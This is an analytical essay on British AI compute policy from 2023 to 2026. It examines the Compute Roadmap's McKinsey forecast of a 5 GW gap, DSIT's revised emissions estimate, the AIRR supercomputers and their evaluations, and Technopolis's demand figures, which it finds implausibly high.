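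The engineering estimates were also sound. Suppliers told the panel that an exascale machine would take about 18 months from contract to operation, and EPCC now expects roughly a year between the choice of supplier and the start of service. The project missed the panel's dates because the government took almost three and a half years to begin buying the machine. The panel had warned that no money was in place, but it did not estimate the cost of its recommendations, which made the promised £900 million harder to defend or to cut sensibly.

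The review's economic evidence was weak. The panel cited returns of 6.5 to 19.5 times the cost of earlier investments, but took these figures from analyses prepared to support those same investments. For Cambridge-1, a private Nvidia machine, the panel reported a benefit-to-cost ratio of 12.1, but its own figures of $825 million in benefits and $100 million in costs give a ratio of 8.25.

The review's largest gap was its evidence on demand, as the panel acknowledged. Cloud companies did not publish usage figures, public facilities did not routinely record the applications they rejected, and nobody knew how much compute businesses wanted but could not get. DSIT's internal projections had demand for high-performance computing growing to at most 2.7 times its 2022 level by 2032, or about 10% a year. The panel also wrote that the compute used to train leading AI models was doubling every six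 months, which would multiply it a millionfold in a decade. Elsewhere it put the growth over the previous decade at ten billionfold. These figures do not strictly contradict the projections, because they cover only the most extreme users rather than the whole market, but a planner could have used the range to justify almost any size of machine.

The panel also treated electricity mainly as an environmental matter. It expected an exascale computer to use about 0.05% of Britain's supply, which was reasonable for one public machine. It made no estimate for the private data centres that would do most of the country's AI computing. Two years later, DSIT forecast national demand in gigawatts.

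## The UK Compute Roadmap of 2025 and its forecast of supply and demand

The panel behind the Future of Compute Review could not find out how much computing power British businesses wanted. DSIT made a new attempt on 17 July 2025, when it published the UK Compute Roadmap with an annex of evidence. For the annex, McKinsey forecast national supply and demand up to 2035, including private data centres. The forecast's best-known result is that Britain could be 5 GW short by 2030, nearly three times the capacity of all the country's data centres in 2024. DSIT later replaced the annex's estimate of greenhouse gas emissions, which was roughly a hundred times too low.

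### The Roadmap's targets

DSIT committed up to £2 billion to public compute between 2025 and 2030. It allotted more than £1 billion of this to AIRR, to raise its capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, and up to £750 million to the Edinburgh supercomputer. The department also guaranteed computing time to the AI Security Institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

DSIT also planned to share machines with foreign partners, and named Canada, France and the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC. It mentioned the United States only as a long-standing ally. Two months later, the UK and the US signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which included a clause on computing time.

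Private companies would supply most of the country's compute. DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" data centre capacity by 2030. To attract it, DSIT planned AI Growth Zones, where developers get faster planning permission and help with electricity. Each main site should be able to serve at least 500 MW by 2030, and one should exceed 1 GW. One site of 1 GW and ten of 500 MW would provide the 6 GW.

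DSIT called 6 GW of AI capacity a threefold increase on existing capacity, but the existing 1.8 GW covers data centres of every kind. McKinsey put AI capacity at only 0.5 GW in 2025, so 6 GW would be about twelve times as much. It is also unclear what the 6 GW represents, because the Roadmap forecasts it as what the country will need, while the annex gives it as what the Growth Zones can deliver. The annex also warns that McKinsey's work is preliminary and not "an agreed government forecast".

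### How McKinsey forecast supply

McKinsey began with the roughly 330 data centres already in Britain, which together can power 1.8 GW of computing equipment. It then added new capacity in two parts, according to the methodology DSIT published.

The first part was a list of projects that developers had announced or were already building, with their expected opening dates, taken from a commercial database. The second was an estimate of projects not yet announced. McKinsey forecast worldwide data-centre spending by the five largest cloud companies, multiplied it by Britain's likely share, and used its own cost estimates to work out how many gigawatts that spending would build.

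The Roadmap puts cloud companies' spending commitments for 2025 at more than $300 billion. Britain's share has historically been about 9%, and McKinsey expected it to fall to 5% by 2030 because of expensive electricity, high building costs and slow planning. At $300 billion, a 9% share would bring Britain $27 billion and a 5% share $15 billion. McKinsey took the share from interviews with experts whom DSIT does not name.

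McKinsey then reduced the total to allow for projects that would never open and for delays in connecting sites to the grid. For the years after 2030 it extended the earlier growth rate, subject to limits such as how fast the country's power supply could expand. The result was three scenarios for 2035:

- 5.4 GW if planning and grid delays continue and Britain becomes less attractive to investors
- 8.5 GW if the grid delays end but electricity stays expensive and planning stays complicated
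- 11 GW if the government makes major reforms and Britain wins a larger share of global investment

### How McKinsey forecast demand

McKinsey estimated demand separately for each use and added up the results.

For businesses running AI models, the forecast started from the work that AI could automate in each industry. It estimated how many firms would adopt generative AI, what they would spend and how much computing their uses would require. It then converted the spending into power by dividing it by a data centre's running cost per watt. For example, if British banks spent £950 million a year on AI, they would need 100 MW at £9.50 a watt, the annex's figure for London. If better technology halved the cost per watt, the same spending would imply 200 MW, so an error in the cost has as much effect as an error in the spending.

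McKinsey estimated consumer demand by multiplying the number of times a day an internet user would use a chatbot by the computing power each exchange would need. For training, it took the known costs of developers such as OpenAI, extended their past growth and again converted money into power. It based demand for other AI work on forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, and demand for traditional computing on shipments of ordinary processors. For public services, health and defence, it used a method like the one for businesses.

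Most figures after 2030 are extrapolations from global trends. DSIT published the model's steps but few of its values, such as the adoption rates or the computing power per exchange, so nobody outside the department can rerun it. The sources in the footnotes range from chip specifications to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts extremely fast AI progress.

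The result probably depends most on assumptions about how many people and firms will use AI and how much computing each use will take, both of which change quickly. McKinsey thought the computing needed per token could grow by up to 1.3 times a year, which compounds to 3.7 times in five years. But DSIT also reports that the energy used per ChatGPT prompt had fallen by a factor of ten since 2023. Such efficiency gains could reduce demand or attract so many new users that demand rises, and the annex allows for both.

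The consumer forecast may be too low for a different reason. McKinsey estimated the computing per exchange from past trends, and as of 2025 most use had been conversation, whereas an AI agent can work for hours on a single request.

### The results and the 5 GW gap

Demand and supply both start at 1.8 GW in 2024. In the medium scenario, demand reaches 6.3 GW in 2030 and 9.6 GW in 2035. Demand in 2035 is 7.4 GW in the low scenario and 13.6 GW in the high scenario. Traditional computing grows by 6% a year and reaches 2.4 GW in all three scenarios, so AI accounts for the difference between them.

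The compute gap is demand minus supply. McKinsey made three forecasts of each, so there are nine possible gaps for any year. DSIT's headline figure of 5 GW comes from subtracting a supply of 3.3 GW from the high demand forecast of 8.5 GW. McKinsey thought medium demand more likely, which gives a gap of 3 GW, or 2.7 GW for AI alone. Those figures are in the methodology at the back of the annex, but the summary gives only the 5 GW figure.

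DSIT calls its supply forecast of 3.3 GW in 2030 the "base" case, which sounds like the middle of its three scenarios, but the figure fits the low scenario much better. The annex's chart of medium supply shows 5.3 GW in 2030, made up of 3.2 GW of AI capacity and 2.1 GW of other capacity. If supply grows from 1.8 GW to 3.3 GW in six years and then continues at the same percentage rate, it reaches about 5.5 GW in 2035, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW.

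| Demand in 2030 | If supply is 3.3 GW | If supply is 5.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW short | 0.2 GW spare |
| Medium: 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW short | 1.0 GW short |
| High: 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW short | 3.2 GW short |

So the headline probably combines the highest demand with the lowest supply. In one passage DSIT wrote that the gap could be "up to" 5 GW, but it also wrote that supply could fall short "even under optimistic conditions". With the chart's low demand and medium supply, there would be no shortage.

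A gap of this kind is also hard to observe. The model already has one for 2025, when medium demand is 2.4 GW and supply is 1.8 GW. Faced with that 0.6 GW shortfall, British companies must have used foreign data centres, paid more for less computing, or done without. In a real market, a shortage raises prices, which discourages some customers and encourages developers to build, but the published method does not account for this. It is safer to read the gap as a rough estimate of how much computing Britain might buy from abroad or go without.

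Even the 1.8 GW for 2024 measures what data centres could power. They consume a little over 2% of the country's electricity, and average national demand is about 37 GW, so their average use is roughly 0.8 GW, less than half their capacity.

McKinsey's supply forecast could be too low. By early 2026 the energy regulator Ofgem had counted 71 planned data centres with financial commitments, which would need about 20 GW. Even if most of these projects fail, the rest could exceed the 3.3 GW McKinsey forecast, although Ofgem's count does not show whether companies are building them.

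### Figures that seem to conflict

The UK government's press release on the day of publication, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*, said that demand would grow by a factor of 5.7 by 2035, while the annex gives a factor of 7.5. Both come from the high scenario. The 13.6 GW forecast for 2035 is about 7.5 times the 1.8 GW of 2024 and 5.7 times the 2.4 GW of 2025, so the press release used a later starting year. It also presented the highest of three scenarios as what the government expected. In the medium scenario, demand grows fourfold from 2025.

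Both documents also mislabel these multiples. The annex's summary describes the rise from 1.8 to 13.6 GW as growth in "AI compute demand", but the figures include ordinary computing. AI made up about a third of demand in 2024, or 0.6 GW, and reaches 11.2 GW in the high scenario. Demand for AI compute would therefore grow nearly twentyfold, far more than total demand.

The two figures for inference are easier to reconcile. Both are shares of total demand in 2035, but the 62% in the summary covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. The range of 57–71% covers all inference, including older kinds of AI such as those that flag suspicious payments. DSIT did not explain the difference.

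DSIT overestimates how many chips a gigawatt can run. It wrote that 1 GW can run about a million high-end chips, assuming that each draws 1,000 watts and that nothing else uses power. In Nvidia's own H100 installations, the chips account for only about half of the IT load. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run closer to half a million of the newer 1,000-watt chips.

The weakest number in the annex is DSIT's estimate of about £9.5 billion for training GPT-4 in Britain. According to the footnotes, analysts added a training cost of £32 million to a year's running costs for a 1 GW data centre, which make up more than 99% of the total. But DSIT also estimated that GPT-4 needed between 10 and 100 MW, at most a tenth of that data centre's capacity.

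Running a data centre costs £9.50 a watt in London, £8.40 in Northern Virginia and £8.50 in Spain and Norway. British electricity was about four times as expensive as American in 2023, but the total cost is only 13% higher in London than in Northern Virginia, so most of the running cost must be something other than power. A company that trains models could save about £1.1 billion a year on a 1 GW site by choosing Virginia over London. That is a reason to build there, though the saving is much smaller than the £9.5 billion cost of running the site in London.

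### Public-sector demand and the twentyfold target

McKinsey expected the public sector to need up to 0.2 GW by 2030, mostly to run AI models in healthcare. DSIT equated this with an extra 420 exaFLOPS, or twenty times the combined capacity of two AIRR machines, Isambard-AI and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. DSIT used the forecast to justify expanding AIRR twentyfold.

The conversion from power to computing capacity depends on how efficient the machines are. Isambard-AI is rated at 21 AI exaFLOPS and was designed to a power limit of 5 MW. At that efficiency, 0.2 GW would supply 840 exaFLOPS, twice DSIT's figure. The chips of 2030 should be much more efficient, so AIRR could reach its target of 420 exaFLOPS with less than 0.1 GW.

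The larger difficulty is that the forecast and the target concern different users. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs a reliable service every day. AIRR gives researchers, start-ups and public bodies computing time for projects, so it could help develop the hospital's model but would not normally run it. DSIT acknowledged that even the expanded AIRR could not meet every need and that some users would have to take priority. The forecast is a reason to buy computing for the health service, but it is little help in estimating how much researchers need. The consultancy Technopolis has since made a separate forecast of researchers' needs.

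### The emissions estimate and its replacement

In the original annex, DSIT (2025) estimated that AI computing in Britain would cause between 25,000 and 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035. It compared this with the annual emissions of 5,000 to 23,600 households.

The estimate failed a simple check by Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. He took DSIT's highest figure and the 11.2 GW of AI data centres that went with it, and assumed that they would run at 90% of capacity:

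- 11.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 90% ≈ 88 TWh of electricity a year
- 0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88 TWh ≈ 1.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh

The government aims to cut the grid's carbon intensity to 50 grams per kWh in 2030. At that level the data centres would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year, some thirty times DSIT's highest estimate, which was based on what DSIT called its pessimistic scenario for the grid. The 90% utilisation figure may be too high, since British data centres now seem to run well below capacity, but even with half that utilisation, DSIT's estimate would imply a carbon intensity of only about 3 grams per kWh.

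Gabbatiss then estimated emissions for different shares of gas power. The same data centres would emit about 2 million tonnes a year with 5% gas, and more than 30 million with heavy use of gas. His highest figure, 70 million tonnes, is for an extreme case in which almost 22 GW of data centres run mainly on gas.

After he contacted DSIT, the department deleted its estimate and wrote that it was updating the model. It published a new one in April 2026.

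| | July 2025 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | By 2035, apparently for that year alone | 2025–2035 in total |
| Emissions (million tonnes of CO₂) | 0.025–0.142 | 34–123 |
| Share of UK emissions | Below 0.05% | 0.9–3.4% |
| Water use (cubic metres) | 1.1–1.9 trillion in total by 2035 | 0.1–0.5 trillion in 2035 |

The emissions figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly exaggerates the change. Averaged over ten years, the new range is 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year. The low end is 136 times the old low end, and the high end is 87 times the old high end, which is why Computer Weekly described an increase of around a hundredfold.

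DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) attributes the revision to "new analysis" in its list of changes and does not admit a mistake. But no reasonable assumption about Britain's grid would have produced the first figure. DSIT also changed its account of who did the work. In 2025 it wrote that it had commissioned the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics to assess the environmental effects. The new text describes one person on loan from the firm and makes clear that DSIT was responsible for the results.

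The department now expects emissions to be near the bottom of the range if its clean power plan succeeds. This is too optimistic, because the lowest scenario assumes both a clean grid and the lowest demand for compute, and the government wants much more AI infrastructure than that. A scenario with high demand and a clean grid is closer to its stated policy.

The revision didn't correct the forecast that British AI would use 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. At that rate, data centres would use thousands of litres for every kilowatt-hour of electricity, but a kilowatt-hour of heat can evaporate only about a litre and a half. The original annex printed the British total beside a far smaller estimate for AI worldwide, 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres withdrawn in 2027, which the revision omits. DSIT probably wrote "trillion" where it meant "billion", since dividing by a thousand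 gives a believable result.

McKinsey's forecasts of supply, demand and the gap are the same in both versions.

### The case for public intervention, and its critics

DSIT argues that the market provides too little compute for research. A single H100 could cost up to £36,000, and applicants had asked for far more time on a UKRI cluster of AI chips than was available. Scarcity also affected research results. The team behind RETFound, the eye-scan model, shrank its images from 1,000 pixels across to 128, partly because it lacked enough computing power.

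DSIT calls this a failure to provide "public goods", but the term doesn't quite fit compute. Economists use it for things like street lighting, which one person can use without leaving less for others, whereas a chip that is training one model cannot train another at the same time. The knowledge that researchers produce is much closer to a public good, and universities may buy too little compute because most of the benefit goes to other people. This is a sound reason to subsidise research computing, but it doesn't depend on a 5 GW gap. AIRR's whole expansion would fill at most about 2% of that gap.

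The argument for helping private data centres is different. DSIT blames much of the shortage on slow planning, grid delays and expensive electricity, all of which government policy affects. Faster permits may therefore do more than public spending. DSIT also points to national security and to countries such as France, which is investing €109 billion. However, according to the annex, existing data centres already meet Britain's sovereign needs. The public sector's 0.2 GW would fit easily into even the lowest supply forecast, provided the government reserved and paid for that capacity.

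Critics disagree about whether the plan is too small or too large. In the same month as the Roadmap, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* called the government's early steps important but insufficient, and warned that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 GW by 2030 at the current pace of construction. The campaign group Foxglove objects to the expansion itself. Its head of strategy, Tim Squirrell, argues in the Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres* that unchecked growth could double the country's electricity consumption and is hard to reconcile with the legal commitment to reach net zero by 2050. Bambridge (2026) reports in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* that MPs were also concerned.

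CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026), submitted as evidence to a parliamentary committee, examines how far data centres can crowd out other users of scarce resources. A grid connection given to a data centre, for example, is unavailable to a factory or a housing estate. The compute model does not account for such losses when it estimates what Britain would lose without more data centres.

The industry replies that data centres help pay for clean power. Katie Davies of techUK told Gabbatiss that data centres' long-term contracts with wind and solar companies lead to new generation that might not otherwise exist. The consultancy Aurora Energy Research thinks such contracts could support 19 GW of renewables, but adds that gas and other carbon-intensive sources would probably supply the remaining power if wind, solar and the grid don't grow fast enough. The emissions estimate also depends on how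 fast they grow.

### The sovereign compute strategy of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 Starmer opened London Tech Week by announcing "a new strategy to develop sovereign compute capability", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. The details are in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which deals mainly with chips. Its largest items are:

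- £750 million for a new AI supercomputer in AIRR, due in 2030
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a fund that invests in chip companies
- £120 million to help British companies develop and test hardware
- £80 million for training engineers and chip designers

An £18 million programme on hardware security brings the total to just over £1.1 billion. The plan's £400 million for specialised chips is part of the supercomputer's £750 million, although Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) describes the wider strategy as building on that commitment. This supercomputer is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which also has a budget of up to £750 million.

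Some of the money was probably not new. The Roadmap had already set aside about £750 million for expanding AIRR from 2027, and DSIT did not explain how the two sums relate. Of the £80 million for skills, £45 million was new. If the supercomputer's budget came from the Roadmap, the plan added about £330 million.

The government's main tool for supporting chip companies is an advance market commitment. The government publishes a technical specification for a product not yet on the market and promises to buy it from companies that succeed in making it. The companies can then show investors that they have a customer. The first £150 million, up from an earlier £100 million, is for chips that run trained AI models and outperform the best existing chips. A further £250 million would buy other specialised chips later, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The government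 hoped that British start-ups such as Fractile and Olix would win some of these orders, but they would have to compete for them.

The 2026 plan changes what Britain means by sovereign compute. In the Roadmap, DSIT required capacity to be in the UK and to serve national goals, but accepted foreign suppliers. The 2026 plan focuses more on who designs the chips. British designs could give the country some bargaining power, though TSMC would probably still make the most advanced chips in Taiwan. DSIT accepts that Britain can't reproduce the whole supply chain.

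The plan would do little to close the compute gap. At the annex's price for an H100, £400 million would buy about 11,000 chips. With their servers, they would draw around 16 MW, or 0.3% of 5 GW. The plan makes more sense as industrial policy, since it might help a few British companies sell chips worldwide.

Demand from start-ups is a better reason for the new supercomputer. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, totalling 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million in a year if it were used for nothing else. Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need, but even half of what they requested would have taken up most of the machine's capacity for a year.

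Days after the announcement, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of American export controls. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026), who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls this "a warning shot". The suspension is a good argument for being able to run models in Britain, but it also shows a limit of a strategy based on hardware. British chips would not have restored access to an American company's models and could only have run alternatives with downloadable weights.

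### What the Burnham government has kept

Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister six weeks after DSIT published its *UK AI Hardware Plan*. His government broke up DSIT, which was responsible for both the plan and the Roadmap. The government website now labels both documents as publications of the Starmer government, but the label does not mean they have been withdrawn.

The new government has kept the Edinburgh supercomputer, which is about a year behind the Roadmap's date of early 2027. The AI Security Institute, which the Roadmap guaranteed computing time, also survived the reorganisation.

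Ministers may be moving away from the Roadmap's position on sovereignty. DSIT had wanted AIRR and the Growth Zones to produce capacity in the UK, "not just capacity rented from abroad". Sixteen months later, the statement with Norway raised the possibility of hosting public machines there.

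## Britain's AI Research Resource and the 2026 studies of use and demand

Private companies own nearly all the capacity in McKinsey's forecast. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the part that the state pays for and lends out free. In late 2026 BIST published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase, an estimate of the economic return on public AI compute, and a forecast of the wider demand for AI compute. The evaluation's findings are modest and mostly believable. The demand forecast starts from a figure that looks about ten times too high.

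### The machines

AIRR began with a £250 million investment in two supercomputers. Isambard-AI accounts for £225 million of that, leaving roughly £25 million for Dawn in Cambridge and any other costs. The chip counts below come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the speeds come from TOP500 and TOP500's *Dawn*.

| | Isambard-AI | Dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 GPUs |
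| Manufacturer | HPE | Dell |
| 64-bit speed in the Top500 test | 216.5 petaFLOP/s | 19.5 petaFLOP/s |
| Top500 rank when first listed | 11th (June 2025) | 40th (November 2023) |
| Rank in November 2025 | 11th | 92nd |
| Rank in November 2026 | 15th | 117th |

Dawn fell 77 places in the supercomputer rankings in three years because other countries and companies added faster machines. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, answering for DSIT in February 2026, called Isambard-AI one of the world's top ten public supercomputers. It ranked 11th overall at the time, so her count must have left out company machines.

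The first part of the expansion is a third machine, Zenith, which opened in Cambridge in 2026 and uses AMD's MI355X chips. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* describes it as a £36 million upgrade of Dawn with six times the performance. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as the available machines. Dawn may therefore no longer take AIRR projects, although it was still on the Top500 list in November.

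Zenith's sixfold gain over Dawn depends on what one measures. In June 2026 a new Cambridge machine with MI355X chips entered the TOP500 list in 68th place, at 34.8 petaFLOP/s. The entry is unnamed, so it may be Zenith or its sister machine, Sunrise, which Cambridge developed with the UK Atomic Energy Authority for fusion research. If it is Zenith, then Zenith is only 1.8 times as fast as Dawn at 64-bit precision, and the sixfold gain must apply to the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. The smaller gain would matter to the scientists Cambridge wants to attract, because the university's *Zenith* announcement promises a platform for simulation as well as AI.

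More capacity may come from outside Bristol and Cambridge. A presentation on how AIRR works (Alam, 2026) lists commercial cloud companies as suppliers of an "AIRR Cloud" and Edinburgh's supercomputing centre as a supplier still to be confirmed. The largest planned addition is the £750 million supercomputer due in 2030.

The UK government will need much cheaper computing to reach its twentyfold target. Isambard-AI cost about £10.7 million for each of its 21 AI exaFLOPS, and at that price the remaining 399 would cost £4.3 billion. The Roadmap set aside a little over £1 billion, so prices have to fall by about three-quarters, which is plausible over five years of chip development. The target will also look easier to reach than it is, because nobody has defined the precision at which AI exaFLOPS are counted, and newer chips do their fastest arithmetic at even lower precision.

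### Who gets time, and how much

Academics, public researchers and small or medium-sized firms can apply for free computing time. They must carry out their projects in Britain and aim to produce benefits there. The Subsidy Control Act, which governs public support for businesses, applies to free computing time as it does to cash. The requirement to work in Britain could hinder the joint US-UK projects that the Technology Prosperity Deal is meant to support.

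Applicants use one website, the AIRRPortal, whichever machine they end up on. DSIT and UKRI managed capacity and demand across the sites, by Alam's account, and the universities run the machines. The UK government set out three routes in its guidance of June 2026:

- Gateway offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, for people new to AI supercomputers or testing their code before a larger application.
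- Rapid Access offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, for small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product that they have not yet put on the market.
- Innovator offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months for larger projects, and closed to applications in January 2026.

A Gateway award is enough for much academic work. The RETFound team used at most 11,500 hours on A100 chips to train its eye-scan model, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 hours on Isambard-AI. The largest Innovator award is equivalent to using about 34 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips for six months. At 40% of peak speed, that would be enough for two training runs of 10²³ operations, the threshold DSIT uses for large models.

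Start-ups can also get computing time through the government's Sovereign AI fund. In three months, applicants to the fund requested more time than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. By contrast, if 900 Gateway projects used their full allowance, they would use 9 million GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the machine's annual capacity.

### What the users report

The consultancy London Economics carried out the *Baseline evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (AIRR). Salmon (2026) reports its main findings in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, an article for a research policy news service. The consultants studied how the government set up AIRR and its first period of operation, and they surveyed users. They called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, which usually takes many years.

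Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. Alam counts about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the portal between July 2025 and March 2026, and notes that some users reach the machines without it. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users for Isambard-AI's first year. These higher counts are consistent with the evaluation, whose figure of 414 covers only university projects in AIRR's early phase.

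The vast majority of survey respondents thought AIRR was worth the time it took to get access. About two-fifths of users credited it with new innovations, products or services. That is a high share for machines this new, but "innovations" is a broad term that would cover a new way of labelling microscope images as well as a product with paying customers.

These users had also received free computing time and had reason to want the scheme to continue. A fairer test would compare them with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. London Economics would have struggled to do this for the early period, because it found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand, so few good applicants can have been turned down. It also saw signs that capacity was starting to run short as Sovereign AI allocated more time. A shortage would mean turning down more good applicants, whom the next evaluation could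 use as a comparison group.

Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, says in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* that demand was "pent up" and that use exceeded what his staff expected. The 2023 review found a shortage, which supports his view that the demand already existed. Isambard-AI alone has more than seventeen times the public AI capacity that the review counted.

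### The return of £6 for every £1

The second study, the *UK AI compute benefits realisation report*, gives a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of Britain's public spending on AI compute. The estimate covers public AI compute in general, not just AIRR. Salmon reports the ratio but not the calculation behind it.

To make an estimate of this kind, analysts normally add up what the computing made possible, such as extra profits for firms, the value of new research and the higher earnings of people who gained skills, then subtract what would have happened anyway and divide the remainder by what the public paid. The subtraction is the hard part. A start-up might, for example, train a model on Isambard-AI and go on to earn £5 million. If it would otherwise have given up, the whole £5 million is a benefit of the machine. If it would have rented the same chips from a cloud company, the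 benefit is only the rent it saved.

Isambard-AI had been fully open for little more than a year when BIST published the study, and research can take a decade to earn anything, so much of the £6 must be a forecast. This is less of a problem for ARCHER2, which was near the end of its working life when the same consultants assessed it. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimates benefits of more than £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. AIRR's lower ratio suggests that the consultants did not simply assume AI would bring higher returns than other science. But UKRI, which funds ARCHER2, commissioned that study, and the government commissioned the one on AI compute, so neither is a disinterested check on the other.

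If Isambard-AI runs at full capacity for five years, it will supply about 240 million GPU-hours for £225 million, or 94p an hour, not counting any running costs outside that sum. For a sixfold return, the average hour has to produce about £5.70 in benefits that Britain would not otherwise have had. Many hours will produce nothing, as in any research, so the return depends on a few very successful projects that forecasters can't identify this early.

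### How Technopolis surveyed demand

The third study is *Quantifying artificial intelligence compute user demand*, by the consultancy Technopolis. DSIT commissioned it from Technopolis and London Economics before the department's break-up. Technopolis asked people who use AI compute how much they use and how much more they expect to need, whereas McKinsey started from business spending and chip shipments.

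Technopolis and London Economics' questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, took 15 to 20 minutes and asked about current use, expected growth, and barriers to access. It defined "advanced compute" as high-performance computing for AI, measured by the GPUs it requires. Each organisation or research group could reply only once, but a university and a group within it could both reply and report the same GPUs.

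Anyone who saw the invitation could take part. Trade bodies helped to spread it, including the technology association techUK in its *Call for input*. According to Salmon, Technopolis acknowledges that its way of inviting responses probably gave too much weight to current users of national facilities.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that 100 groups in Britain use AI compute and 20 of them use a national machine. If 15 of those 20 reply to the survey but only 20 of the other 80 do, then users of national machines make up 43% of the replies, although their true share is 20%. People who already run large AI projects are also more likely to spend twenty minutes on a survey about them than people who have barely started. If analysts scale up their use to the whole country, they will overestimate the total. Groups that gave up for lack of chips may never have seen the invitation, which would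 bias the total somewhat in the other direction.

The questions on growth also have a weakness, because respondents were telling the department that hands out free computing time how much they would like, and they lost nothing by giving a high answer.

The results suggest that almost half of users rely on local or private clusters and that industry uses the commercial cloud heavily. National facilities account for just under a third of academics' overall usage. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand across all users.

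Technopolis also searched five years of OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for fields where AI is spreading. Growth was highest in the arts and humanities, at more than 200%. Technopolis concludes that AI is "a cross-disciplinary tool, not a specialist one", and that future demand will probably be spread across many fields. The first claim is fair, but the second doesn't follow from growth rates. A field that goes from 100 papers to 300 has grown by 200% but added only 200 papers, and a historian who writes about AI may never use a GPU. A few groups training large models could still use most of the computing hours.

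### A check on the hours

Technopolis estimates that Britain currently needs 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year, with the H100 as the standard chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Readers can convert these totals into chips and power with the figure of 1.42 kW per H100 from Nvidia's server installations:

- 33–40 billion hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 3.8–4.6 million H100s running all year
- 3.8–4.6 million H100s × 1.42 kW ≈ 5.3–6.5 GW
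- 1.1 trillion hours ÷ 8,760 ≈ 126 million H100s
- 126 million H100s × 1.42 kW ≈ 178 GW

The Roadmap put the capacity of all British data centres at 1.8 GW in 2024, and McKinsey put the capacity of those used for AI at 0.5 GW in 2025. Half a gigawatt of H100s would supply about 3.1 billion GPU-hours a year if no chip were ever idle. So the lowest estimate of current demand is more than ten times what the country's AI data centres could provide. The 178 GW figure is almost five times Britain's average electricity demand.

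The starting figure looks even odder when compared with international estimates. *全CPU架构，中国超算"灵晟"蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world had installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, which leaves a little over 4 million for the rest of the world. Technopolis's figures imply that Britain alone would need about that many.

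Newer, more efficient chips do not explain the gap between current demand and Britain's data centre capacity. Even at the efficiency of Oracle's site in Abilene, the best in the earlier comparison of data centres, current demand would need 3 to 3.7 GW. That is around twice the capacity of all Britain's data centres combined and at least six times the part used for AI. Idle time widens the gap, because twice as many chips are needed if they work only half the time.

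Efficiency matters much more for 2031. If it keeps improving by 40% a year for five years from Abilene's level, 126 million H100-equivalents would need about 19 GW. That is far more believable than 178 GW, but it is still half of Britain's current average electricity demand. It is also more than the 13.6 GW in McKinsey's highest scenario for 2035, a figure that also covers ordinary computing.

The definitions don't help either. Technopolis asked only about high-performance computing for AI, so its total ought to be smaller than the Roadmap's.

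Foreign data centres are a better candidate, because the Roadmap's supply figure leaves out chips that British firms rent abroad. But those firms would have to rent a very large number of chips. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is among the world's largest users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts its compute in late 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It would be strange to count all of that as British, since the company is American-owned and has staff in many countries. Even if Technopolis had done so, it would still have to account for at least 1.3 million more.

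"Demand" may include what people would like to use, whether or not anyone would pay for it. This could explain part of the difference, but it would hardly explain a tenfold difference in the present-day figures, because respondents were describing their current use.

The remaining explanation is an error in the scaling or the units. Dividing the current figure by ten gives 3.3–4 billion hours, or about 0.5–0.65 GW, which almost exactly matches McKinsey's estimate for AI, though this may be a coincidence. A slip from millions to billions is less likely, because 33–40 million hours is less than Isambard-AI alone can supply.

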